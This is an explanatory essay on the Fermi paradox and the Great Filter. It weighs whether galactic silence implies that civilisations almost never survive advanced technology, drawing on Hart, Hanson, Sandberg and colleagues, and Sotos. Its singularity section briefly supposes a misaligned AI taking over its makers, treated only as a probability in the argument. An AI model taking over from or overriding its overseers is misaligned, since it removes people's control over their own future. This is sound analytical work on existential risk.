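# Does a silent galaxy mean that civilisations almost never survive advanced technology?

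## What is the puzzle of the silent galaxy, and what is the Great Filter?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of planets on which a technological civilisation could have arisen and the absence of any confirmed sign of one other than our own. The Milky Way holds on the order of a hundred billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old, so other civilisations have had enough space and time to become conspicuous. This silence has many proposed explanations. Civilisations may almost never arise, may stay at home, or may be hard to see. It is also possible that they arise often but nearly all perish soon after reaching roughly the technology humanity has now. If so, the silence is a warning, and people who already think that advanced AI or some other technology threatens human survival may see it as confirmation.

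### From Fermi's question to Hart's argument

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, probably in the summer of 1950. He never published anything on the subject. What we know of the lunch comes from letters by the three other physicists at the table, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, which Jones printed in *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report. On the way to lunch they had talked about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel. Fermi asked his question later, unprompted, and the others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Konopinski remembered a New Yorker cartoon that blamed saucers for the city's missing trash cans. It ran in the issue of 20 May 1950, which is the best evidence for the date of the lunch.

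York remembered more than the others. In his account, Fermi estimated the probabilities of Earth-like planets, of life arising on such a planet and of that life leading to humans, along with how long high technology was likely to last. Fermi concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. He suggested that none had come because interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or because technological civilisation might not last long enough for anyone to attempt it. York told Jones that his memory of these suggestions was hazy. If he remembered them correctly, the pessimistic explanation dates from the same conversation as the question.

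Michael Hart turned the question into an argument that other civilisations do not exist. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He reasoned that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the Galaxy, as humans have colonised the Earth. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist".

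Hart spent most of his paper arguing against alternative explanations. He thought the stars were within reach, because a nuclear-powered ship could travel at a tenth of the speed of light if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. He also thought there had been enough time. Settlers who moved outward at that speed without pausing would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and rests as long as the voyages would only double the figure. For lack of time to be the explanation, we would have to have appeared within about two million years of the first spacefaring species, which Hart considered a remarkable coincidence in a galaxy about ten billion years old. If visitors had come and left, he argued, someone would still have to explain why no others had come and stayed in all the time available.

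Hart considered several social explanations, including self-destruction in nuclear war, a taste for spiritual contemplation and a policy of leaving the Earth alone as a wildlife preserve. He rejected them all because such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every time. If a mechanism stopped 90 per cent of them, the other tenth could still arrive. He granted that one or two civilisations may have blown themselves up, but found it implausible that every one of 10,000 had done so. He concluded that humanity is probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy. The argument that civilisations almost never survive advanced technology is based on much the same evidence, but it accepts self-destruction as the explanation, which Hart rejected.

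It is doubtful whether this puzzle should be called the "Fermi paradox". Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the phrase to a paper of March 1977 and argued that Fermi had doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Gray also denied that Hart had found a contradiction. Hart's conclusion follows only if interstellar travel is feasible, settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, Earth would be among the worlds they took, and the Galaxy would then stay full for millions or billions of years. Nobody knows whether these conditions hold. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that the name is a matter of history and that the puzzle does not depend on spaceships. The puzzle is why there is no detectable activity or trace of other civilisations, an absence also called the Great Silence.

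Gray seems right that the silence involves no strict contradiction. But Ćirković's wider version of the puzzle is harder to dismiss, because a civilisation that never leaves home could still be detected by its signals or engineering. The silence is better treated as a question of probability. Many people would have expected to see something, and nobody has. How surprising that is depends on how many civilisations we should have expected.

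### The Drake equation

The usual tool for that estimate is older than Hart's paper. On 1 November 1961, as National Geographic (2014) recounts, the radio astronomer Frank Drake chalked an equation on a board at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia. It served as the agenda for the first meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Drake called the result N. It carries a subscript here, because plain N has another use below:

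$$N_{\text{Drake}} = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

The result is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect now. The definitions below follow the SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation*.

| Factor | Meaning | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year | Measured |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of those stars with planets | Measured, probably close to 1 |
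| $n_e$ | Planets per system with an environment suitable for life | Partly measured |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | Guess |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges | Guess |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of civilisations whose technology produces detectable signs | Guess |
| $L$ | Average number of years for which they produce such signs | Guess |

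Drake compared the calculation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six factors give the number of new civilisations each year, and L is their average lifetime in years. The people at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilisation appears each year, which makes the total about equal to L. Drake himself estimated 10,000 civilisations, in effect assuming that they last 10,000 years. Other estimates range from one (ours) to several million.

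In 1961 astronomers knew only the first factor, the rate of star formation. They now put it at about two solar masses a year in the Galaxy, according to *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026). CUNY's textbook chapter *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox* reports that data from the Kepler space telescope suggest essentially every star has at least one planet. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* puts the share at only about 20 per cent, but this fivefold disagreement is small compared with the uncertainty in the later factors.

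The closest thing to a measurement of $n_e$ is the number of roughly Earth-sized planets per Sun-like star in the habitable zone, the range of orbits where liquid water could exist on the surface. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, report the Kepler team's final result as 0.37 to 0.60 for a narrow definition of the zone and 0.58 to 0.88 for a generous one, but add that a planet in the zone is not necessarily habitable. Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, explain that published estimates disagree by more than a factor of ten because planets like Earth are at the limit of what Kepler could detect, so researchers have to extrapolate from larger planets on shorter orbits.

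Nobody has measured the remaining four factors on any planet but Earth. The equation also doesn't allow for a civilisation that spreads from star to star, the case Hart cared about. Oddly, it multiplies the probabilities of getting from one step to the next up to our own level of technology, then switches to a civilisation's lifetime, as though every civilisation must end and nothing could follow it.

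### Hanson's Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson noticed that switch and replaced the lifetime with one more step. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, laid out a path from dead matter to lasting expansion across space:

1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
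8. where we are now
9. a "colonization explosion"

Hanson used "explosion" to mean an expansion too large for any single disaster to stop, moving outward at close to the speed of light and visibly altering the places it reached. We see no such expansion in our galaxy or in others. Since the visible universe contains about 10²² stars, he inferred that the chance of a given star producing one is not much more than one in 10²². At least one step on the path from a star to such an expansion must therefore be very improbable. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes the whole path so unlikely.

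The Great Filter need not be a single barrier, because small probabilities multiply. Hanson illustrated this with eleven hurdles. Nine are biological, one is getting the right planet around the right star, and the last is humanity's "either succeeding or destroying itself soon". If one candidate in a hundred clears each hurdle, one in 10²² clears all eleven. Humanity would then have only a one per cent chance of succeeding, even with ten of the hurdles behind it. Hanson did not claim that the hurdles are equally hard, and for him the ominous question was how much of the filter lies in the last one.

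An early filter lies mostly before our stage. Life may almost never begin, for instance, or almost never get beyond single cells. In that case humanity has already been improbably lucky, and the silence gives us no particular reason to fear for our future. A late filter lies mostly between our stage and visible expansion, which would mean that many civilisations have reached our stage and almost none have gone further. Bostrom's 2008 essay *Where Are They* likewise describes the filter as either behind us or ahead of us. Hanson concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are, so evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news.

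Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lay in biology, the part of the path he believed we understand least. He considered it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage escapes war or ecological disaster. Even that rate would account for a factor of only 10⁶ out of 10²², leaving a factor of 10¹⁶ to be explained by something else. The total filter required is much smaller if we consider only the Milky Way, which has about 10¹¹ stars. How strong a late filter has to be therefore depends partly on how far away we could notice a civilisation.

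### Existential risk and the singularity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in a 2002 paper, for threats that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition covers an unbreakable worldwide tyranny, or a collapse from which a civilisation never recovers its technology, even if billions of its members survive. Hanson's last hurdle is similarly broad, since besides self-destruction he mentioned the possibility of "permanently banning colonization", which would keep a species from settling other stars without killing anyone.

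A technological singularity is a runaway rise in machine intelligence beyond that of the machines' makers. The word goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to him. They had discussed accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better successor, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. A singularity becomes an existential catastrophe if the machines destroy their makers or permanently shut them out of their own future, but it is not one by definition.

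### What the silence limits

*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) reduces Hanson's path to three quantities. N is the number of suitable planets, p is the chance that one of them produces a civilisation at our stage, and q is the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible. An early filter means a tiny p, and a late filter means a tiny q. This report also uses M for N × p, the expected number of civilisations that have reached our stage. The expected number of visible civilisations is then M × q, or N × p × q. Verendel and Häggström took N over the whole observable universe, perhaps 10²² planets, and took the silence to suggest that N × p × q is at most of the order of one. They called this a plausible conjecture.

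Suppose a galaxy has a billion suitable planets, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, and what happens on one does not affect the others. Here are three ways to complete the example.

| p | M | q | Expected visible civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.5 |

In each case the chance that the galaxy contains no visible civilisation is about 61 per cent (e to the power −0.5), so seeing none gives an astronomer no evidence about which row describes her galaxy. It does let her almost rule out some other combinations. If p were 1 in 100,000 and q were 1 in 2, she should expect 5,000 visible civilisations, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero.

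In the top row, a civilisation like hers has an even chance of becoming visible, but in the bottom row it has one chance in two million. To find out which row applies to her species, she has to work out M by studying planets and biology, because the silence fixes only the product of M and q. Even then, q would not be her species' chance of survival, because a civilisation can fail to become visible without being harmed.

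## How does the argument get from silence to almost certain doom?

The silence limits only how many civilisations became visible. Getting from there to a forecast for humanity takes several further claims, some of which are easy to leave unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. No civilisation other than our own is visible.
2. Many civilisations have reached our stage.
3. Any that survived would be visible by now.
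4. What stopped the others was existential catastrophe, chiefly at the technological singularity.
5. Humanity's odds are like theirs.

Therefore humanity's chance of surviving a technological singularity is negligible.

### What happens without each premise

Almost nobody disputes that the sky looks empty, but premise 2 is more contentious. Without it, the Galaxy may be silent because nobody else has got this far, and then the silence is no evidence about what happens to civilisations that do. People easily overlook this premise. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* lists the non-existence of aliens among the biggest risks because it "implies some powerful future Great Filter". But aliens would also be absent if life almost never begins, and the filter would then be in our past. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, call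 pessimism based on the silence unfounded, because they think the improbable step was more likely the origin of life than anything still to come.

Without premise 3, the Galaxy could contain any number of thriving civilisations that stay at home or that we can't detect. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Fermi paradox* notes that if civilisations like ours almost never settle the stars, the reason may be either early extinction or that interstellar colonisation is infeasible. In his blog post *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson suggested that humans might always stop anyone who tries to leave and start a visible wave of colonisation. He thought that unless they are more than 99 per cent likely to keep this up forever, they face poor odds of surviving long enough to have the choice.

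Premise 4 requires a disaster from which a civilisation never recovers. Bostrom pointed out that a species on an older planet could have collapsed a thousand times before it succeeded and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. He thought new technology was the most likely cause of such a disaster, and his candidates included superintelligent AI with destructive goals, engineered germs and nuclear war.

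The conclusion is about the singularity, so it matters which of these disasters is responsible. If nearly all civilisations die of engineered germs before they can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the few that do build one might usually survive it. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a filter that doesn't involve a singularity. In this account, a species that invents medicine and contraception has fewer and fewer children until it dies out, and the machines that had been doing its work then stop because they were only tools. Dougan sees no reason why this should not apply to other species, but that extrapolates from a single species.

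Premise 5 uses a statistic about other civilisations to forecast our own future. Bostrom wrote that we have no reason to expect better luck than most other species at our stage. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, called the general idea "mirroring". If Earth is typical, its future should, on average, resemble what has already happened on older inhabited planets, so whatever explains the silence probably applies to us too. If other civilisations destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons, humanity is overwhelmingly likely to do the same. If asteroids and supervolcanoes killed them, such disasters must be more common than Earth's history suggests, and we have survived so far by luck.

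Mirroring works equally well for a permanent worldwide tyranny, another of Ćirković's examples, so it doesn't support the singularity over any other cause. Ćirković also didn't think that it forces us to be pessimistic. He favoured explanations in which large natural catastrophes delayed the development of intelligent life across the Galaxy until recently, which would let us be optimistic both about finding others and about our own future.

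### How tight the limit is

Verendel and Häggström treat the silence as a long run of independent trials, one for each planet, all of which failed. The same treatment works for civilisations. If M of them have reached our stage and each has a chance q of becoming visible, the chance that none does is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-Mq}$$

To get a 95 per cent upper limit on q, a statistician looks for the value at which a silent galaxy would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

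$$e^{-Mq} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{\ln 20}{M} \approx \frac{3}{M}$$

If q were any larger, fewer than one galaxy in twenty would be as silent as ours. The approximation is accurate only when q is small, so the first two rows of the table come from the exact formula, (1 − q)^M.

| M | Upper limit on q |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

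M should count only the civilisations that reached our stage long enough ago to have become visible, which excludes any that invented radio last century. The calculation also assumes civilisations succeed or fail independently of one another.

We can't say that q has a 95 per cent probability of being below the 95 per cent limit without a prior, which is a view of how likely each value of q was before anyone looked at the sky. A uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives almost exactly the same limit. But Verendel and Häggström warn that a uniform prior is a modelling choice and isn't inherently more objective than other priors.

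If astronomers found exactly one visible civilisation and M were still 10,000, the 95 per cent limit on q would rise only from 3/M, or 0.03 per cent, to about 4.7/M, or 0.05 per cent. The limit depends far more on the size of M than on whether astronomers see one civilisation or none.

The limit on q is a limit on visibility, but the argument is about survival. Let s be the chance that a civilisation at our stage survives, and v the chance that a survivor is visible. Then q is at least s × v, so s is at most 3/(M × v). If M is 10,000 and every survivor is visible, the chance of survival is at most 0.03 per cent. If only one survivor in a thousand is visible, the limit rises to 30 per cent, which is too high to call "negligible".

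Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, express a similar limit in years. They assume that the Galaxy has about a million habitable planets, and that each can support life for about five billion years and produces one technological civilisation in that time. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average. If civilisations typically lasted longer than that, more than one would usually exist at once. Rahvar and Rouhani take the silence to mean that ours is the only one now, so the typical lifespan can be no more than about 5,000 years.

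Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their figures should be read as upper bounds under optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, "not as predictions of actual lifespans". Real lifespans could be much shorter, or much longer if technology rarely evolves. If one habitable planet in a hundred produced a civilisation, for example, the limit would be 500,000 years. They consider anything from 100,000 to ten million habitable planets plausible, a range that alone puts the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500.

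Even on the optimistic assumptions, the silence does not require civilisations to die out within 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations existing at the same time would need to last about 100,000 years to detect or reach each other. They conclude that lifespans between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with the silence, since several civilisations could arise and disappear without detecting one another. The paper therefore does not show that humanity has 5,000 years left.

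### From a serious risk to a nearly universal one

Suppose a million civilisations have reached our stage and some catastrophe destroys 99 per cent of them. Even that leaves 10,000 survivors, all of which should be visible if premise 3 is true. Sandberg and colleagues likewise argue that self-destruction by only 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox. The catastrophe would have to destroy 99.9997 per cent to reduce the expected number of survivors to three.

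The argument often seems more persuasive than it should because it is easy to confuse a serious risk with one that is almost always lethal. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent takes the risk seriously, as does someone who puts it at 90 per cent. But if M is 10,000 and survivors are visible, the first person should expect to see 9,000 civilisations and the second 1,000. We see none, so the silence confirms neither estimate, and both people should ask whether M is really 10,000 before raising their estimates to 99.97 per cent.

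Bostrom wrote that a risk is a plausible Great Filter only if it could destroy virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations. A significant chance of destroying humanity is not enough. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would get lucky. He suggested instead a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations eventually discover and whose discovery almost always leads to disaster.

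Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, knows of no physical or biological cause that would act with nearly 100 per cent efficiency at the same stage on virtually every habitable planet, though he allows that we may not have discovered it yet. Ćirković objects to self-destruction as an explanation on similar grounds. If every civilisation destroys itself separately, a great many local causes have to produce the same result independently. He prefers explanations with few causes, such as a gamma-ray burst that sets back life across a large part of the Galaxy.

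A decent answer to Ćirković's objection is that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a sufficiently dangerous invention would be a common cause of many separate extinctions. But the inventors would still differ in biology, politics and caution. The answer works only if the invention is easy enough for almost all of them to find and so hard to handle that almost none of these differences matter.

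Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, tries to prove that there is such a danger. He claims that any technology that lets a civilisation leave a noticeable mark on the scale of a star "inherently presents an existential risk", and that civilisations will inevitably use it to ruin their own prospects. The danger he has in mind is a hoard of resources collapsing into a black hole, not AI. He defines life and intelligence so that every agent tries to keep as many options open as possible, which he equates with hoarding resources. In his account, whoever starts with the most grows fastest and ends up with nearly everything. The hoard is easiest to guard as a single sphere, because the effort of defence grows with the surface and the amount stored grows with the volume. Eventually the sphere becomes so massive that it collapses.

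Berezin argues that nobody would stop this because anyone who held back would lose out to a rival. He thinks the risk accumulates to near certainty over the time an interstellar civilisation needs to develop. Despite his title, the argument assumes a lot about how agents behave, including that no agreement between them ever holds. It is also an odd explanation for silence, since a civilisation that had gathered so much matter should have been conspicuous long before the collapse. Berezin says his proof does not cover a civilisation consisting of a single agent, which a singularity could produce if one machine ends up in control.

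Without a proof of this kind, we have to infer the near-universal danger from the silence itself, which can be legitimate. Hanson argued that if our prospects are bleak, at least one disaster scenario must be much more probable than it otherwise looks. The blog post *The Great Filter isn't magic either* adds that we should then be most suspicious of the risks whose size we are most unsure about. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids fairly well, so evidence of a late filter would hardly change that estimate. Estimates of the danger from biotechnology, and presumably from advanced AI, are poor and could be far too low. However, the inference is only as strong as the evidence that M is large and that survivors are visible, and the prior belief that AI is a serious risk adds very little to it.

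### Risks that recur

A pessimist can fairly reply that a civilisation faces the risk more than once. If the chance of extinction is h in each century, the chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − h) to the power t, which eventually becomes tiny for any h above zero. Bruce Schneier's blog post *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022) argues informally that once technology allows a small group of people to destroy the species, "sooner or later they will".

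If a civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of dying out each century, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years and a one in a million chance of surviving for about 13,100 years.

| Risk per century | Years until one in 10,000 is left | Years until one in a million is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,700 | 13,100 |
| 1% | 92,000 | 137,000 |
| 0.1% | 920,000 | 1,380,000 |

All these times are short compared with the age of the Galaxy. A risk that is serious over one century could therefore destroy nearly every civilisation given enough time, which is the step the argument was missing.

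Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out a version of this for biotechnology. His model has two parameters. E is the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) who could end their civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that the civilisation lasts y years is then

$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Half of all civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years, and half of those that remain are gone after each further period of the same length. After 80 of these median lifetimes, only about one in 10²⁴ is left. Sotos put the number of stars in the visible universe at about 10²⁴, so this would be enough to silence all of it. In his example, a million people (E) have the means to end civilisation, and each has a one in a billion chance (P) of doing so in any year. The median lifetime is then 700 years,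 and only about one in 10²⁴ civilisations is left after 56,000 years.

Sotos chose biotechnology because he expects every technological species to develop it. Whatever their biology, evolved creatures will inherit imperfections and want to cure them, and anyone who can cure a genetic disease can also cause one. He also thinks biotechnology is much easier than interstellar colonisation and so will usually come first. To gauge how large E might become, he counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques. Between 2008 and 2015, more than 1.5 million published at least one, and nearly 180,000 published five or more. He put E for nuclear weapons at about 2, representing the leaders of the United States and Russia.

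The number of authors is a very rough proxy, since hardly any of them could end civilisation now, and nobody has measured P. But the model's most important assumption is that E and P never change. Sotos concedes that this is unlikely in a real civilisation. A good defence against engineered germs could reduce E to zero, but he replies that there may be a huge number of possible attacks, each needing its own defence. If there are a million and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts for a million years. He calls these considerations speculative.

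The danger also has to last until the civilisation becomes visible. A risk of 10 per cent a century would take about 7,700 years to reduce 10,000 civilisations to three. If they could make themselves safe within a thousand years, about 3,500 would survive. They could become safe by spreading out, since no single disaster could stop an expansion on the scale Hanson had in mind. Sotos likewise says his model should treat a civilisation on several planets as several civilisations, since one attack need not kill them all.

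Differences between civilisations are a bigger problem for the pessimist. Sotos gives every civilisation the same E and P. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of civilisations face a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe each century, and the other 1 per cent reduce that risk to 0.01 per cent. After 13,100 years almost all of the first group are gone but almost all of the second survive, so about one civilisation in a hundred is left instead of one in a million. Out of 10,000 civilisations, about 100 would remain. Hart's objection therefore still applies. Because risk compounds, catastrophe no longer has to be nearly certain in any one century, but the pessimist's argument still requires virtually every civilisation to fail to bring its risk down.

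Peacock's own theory allows for more gradual losses. He thinks the Great Filter is simply the statistics of surviving many dangers, and that the number of dangers matters more than the type. He borrows, only as a working hypothesis, a rule that Alfred Lotka found in 1926 for scientific publications, in which the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². If survival follows the same rule, going from 10 dangers to 100 reduces the number of survivors by a factor of 100. If each danger independently killed half of those who faced it, the factor would be about 10²⁷. Lotka's rule would make long-lived civilisations uncommon, but it can't easily produce an empty galaxy when M is large.

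The history of life on Earth also gives a reason to distrust long extrapolations of this kind. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, remarks that someone who did not know this history might conclude, from all the crises that could arise, that life had almost no chance of lasting billions of years. However, nobody would be here to observe that history if life had not lasted. Other species also could not create dangers such as engineered pandemics, so the record of life in general may be a poor guide to the prospects of a technological species.

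### Does a singularity compound?

Risk compounds only with repeated exposure, but a technological singularity, as most people imagine it, happens once. If each civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it, then 1,000 out of 10,000 survive, and the singularity does not kill any of those survivors later.

A long wait before anyone builds such a machine does not make disaster more likely to come first, even if many companies or governments are trying to build one. Suppose that in each short period there is a small chance a that someone creates a misaligned AI that takes over, and a small chance b that someone creates a safe one able to prevent this. The chance that disaster comes first is then a/(a + b), however long the wait. If M is 10,000, this chance must be 99.97 per cent to explain the silence, so the fatal outcome would have to be more than 3,000 times as likely as the safe one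 in every period. This again means claiming that the technology is almost always fatal.

The risk from a singularity could compound if the singularity were a series of transitions. In Good's original description, each machine designs a better successor, so a civilisation might need its machines to keep acceptable goals through every redesign. If each of twelve independent redesigns had an even chance of failure, only about one civilisation in 4,000 would survive. But the redesigns would probably not be independent. Methods that worked once may work again, and machines that share their makers' goals would have a reason to pass those goals on.

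Compounding therefore does little to support the versions in which AI alone causes the silence. One of these is Garrett's proposal, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises as rapid AI development ending civilisations before they are established on more than one planet. Compounding helps more if AI is one danger among several. For instance, a singularity might kill nine civilisations in ten, and thousands of years of engineered germs and wars might destroy the rest. But then a civilisation would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving its singularity, which is far from negligible. The later dangers would also have to persist even though the survivors had a superintelligent machine they could trust, and reducing those dangers is one of the first things they would ask it to do.

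## Have many civilisations reached our stage?

The second premise requires a large M, the expected number of civilisations that have reached our stage. The usual argument is that there are billions of suitable planets, so M is large even if p, the chance that a given planet produces such a civilisation, is small. This fails if p is small enough to offset the number of planets, and nobody knows how small it could be.

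### Why an average can mislead

Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is

$$(1-10^{-9})^{10^{11}} \approx e^{-100} \approx 3.7\times10^{-44}$$

An empty galaxy would then be all but impossible, and finding one would be a genuine paradox.

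Now suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor still averages 0.1, so the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21.45 per cent of the time.

The average is misleading because a few very crowded galaxies account for most of it. If all nine factors are close to 0.2, the galaxy has about 51,000 civilisations. But half of all draws give an expected number below about nine, and roughly a quarter give less than one. Similarly, someone who thinks a galaxy is equally likely to hold 200 civilisations or none expects 100 on average, but has no reason to be surprised if it is empty.

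Most calculations with the Drake equation use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this amounts to claiming complete certainty about them all, and that this false certainty creates the Fermi paradox.

### From the toy model to real estimates

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the same idea to the dozens of published estimates of $N_{\text{Drake}}$, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy now. These run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 per cent are above 100. They drew a value for each factor at random from the published values, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30 per cent were below one. Resampling the estimates gave an interval of 27 to 52 per cent for the share below one. In 10 per cent of cases the number was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone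 in the observable universe.

So someone who trusted the field as a whole should have given about a one in three chance to our being alone in the Galaxy. The method measures only how much published authors disagree, though, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Sandberg and colleagues therefore also made estimates of their own, in which the most important factor is the origin of life. They wrote the chance that life appears on a suitable planet as

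$$f_l = 1-e^{-\lambda V t}$$

Here V is the volume of suitable chemical ingredients, t is the time available, and λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time. They thought t could be anything from ten million to ten billion years. V is uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰, because the right reactions may need a thin film of concentrated ingredients near a source of heat.

λ is much more uncertain still. Sandberg and colleagues illustrated this with protein folding. If a protein of moderate size had to find its working shape by random search, it would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured sequences that do so, but before life began there was no evolution to help. Nobody claims that life began by a search as blind as this one. The example shows how quickly a rate can collapse when many parts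 have to come together by chance.

They combined these uncertainties in a bell curve for the logarithm of λVt. The curve is centred on one origin of life per planet, a value they chose because it makes their case harder to make, and its standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It gives about even odds that life starts on most suitable planets, and a 42 per cent chance that fewer than one planet in ten billion ever has life.

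For most of the other factors, they treated every order of magnitude in a range as equally likely. For instance, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence ranged from 0.001 to 1, and a civilisation's lifetime from 100 years to ten billion. The mean number of civilisations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They gave a 52 per cent probability to there being fewer than one civilisation, and 38 per cent to fewer than 10⁻¹⁰.

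These figures don't quite answer the question about M, because a galaxy could have produced many civilisations and still have few now if they don't last long. A variant of the calculation comes closer, in which Sandberg and colleagues set the lifetime and every other factor except $f_l$ to their most optimistic published values. Their credence in fewer than one civilisation was still 41 per cent. Civilisations last a very long time in that version, so an empty galaxy means that hardly any ever arose.

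### Why Sandberg and colleagues reject pessimism

All these credences leave out the silence itself. Sandberg and colleagues next calculated how different kinds of silence should change them.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median $f_l$ | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
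| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No galaxy with a civilisation using most of its starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlers have reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

In this model, the silence drastically lowers the estimate for the origin of life ($f_l$) and at most halves the estimated lifetime of civilisations. Evidence that a product is very small mainly lowers the factors that could easily have been very small, which here means $f_l$. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct", so they call pessimism based on it unfounded.

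The last row is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The formula given for that row depends on how often civilisations appear, not on how long they last, so no observation could have lowered the estimated lifetime. The middle rows are a fairer test, and they support the same conclusion.

Sandberg and colleagues also say that their conclusion would no longer hold if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if $f_c$, the fraction of civilisations that become detectable, turned out to be radically uncertain. They gave $f_c$ a range of only 0.01 to 1, based on published estimates, while admitting that the people who made those estimates clearly had a broader range in mind. A pessimist who thinks this fraction could as easily be one in a billion as one in ten would have to lower their estimate of it as well because of the silence.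 The disagreement is therefore about whether we are as ignorant of what happens to civilisations as we are of how life begins.

### How much depends on the origin of life?

Fodor objects in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that multiplying many uncertain numbers, most of which cannot exceed one, biases the result towards an empty galaxy. A commenter correctly replied that multiplying probabilities is not biased, but the number of separate factors does affect the result. If the toy model had a single factor, equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and two in a billion, the expected number of civilisations would still be 100, but the galaxy would be empty only 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.45 per cent for nine factors. The higher figure is justified only if there really are nine factors and our uncertainty about each is independent of the others.

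Fodor's more important complaint is that the result comes largely from $f_l$, which he thinks Sandberg and colleagues modelled in an unusual way without clear justification. When he re-estimated the model with assumptions he considered more plausible, the paradox returned.

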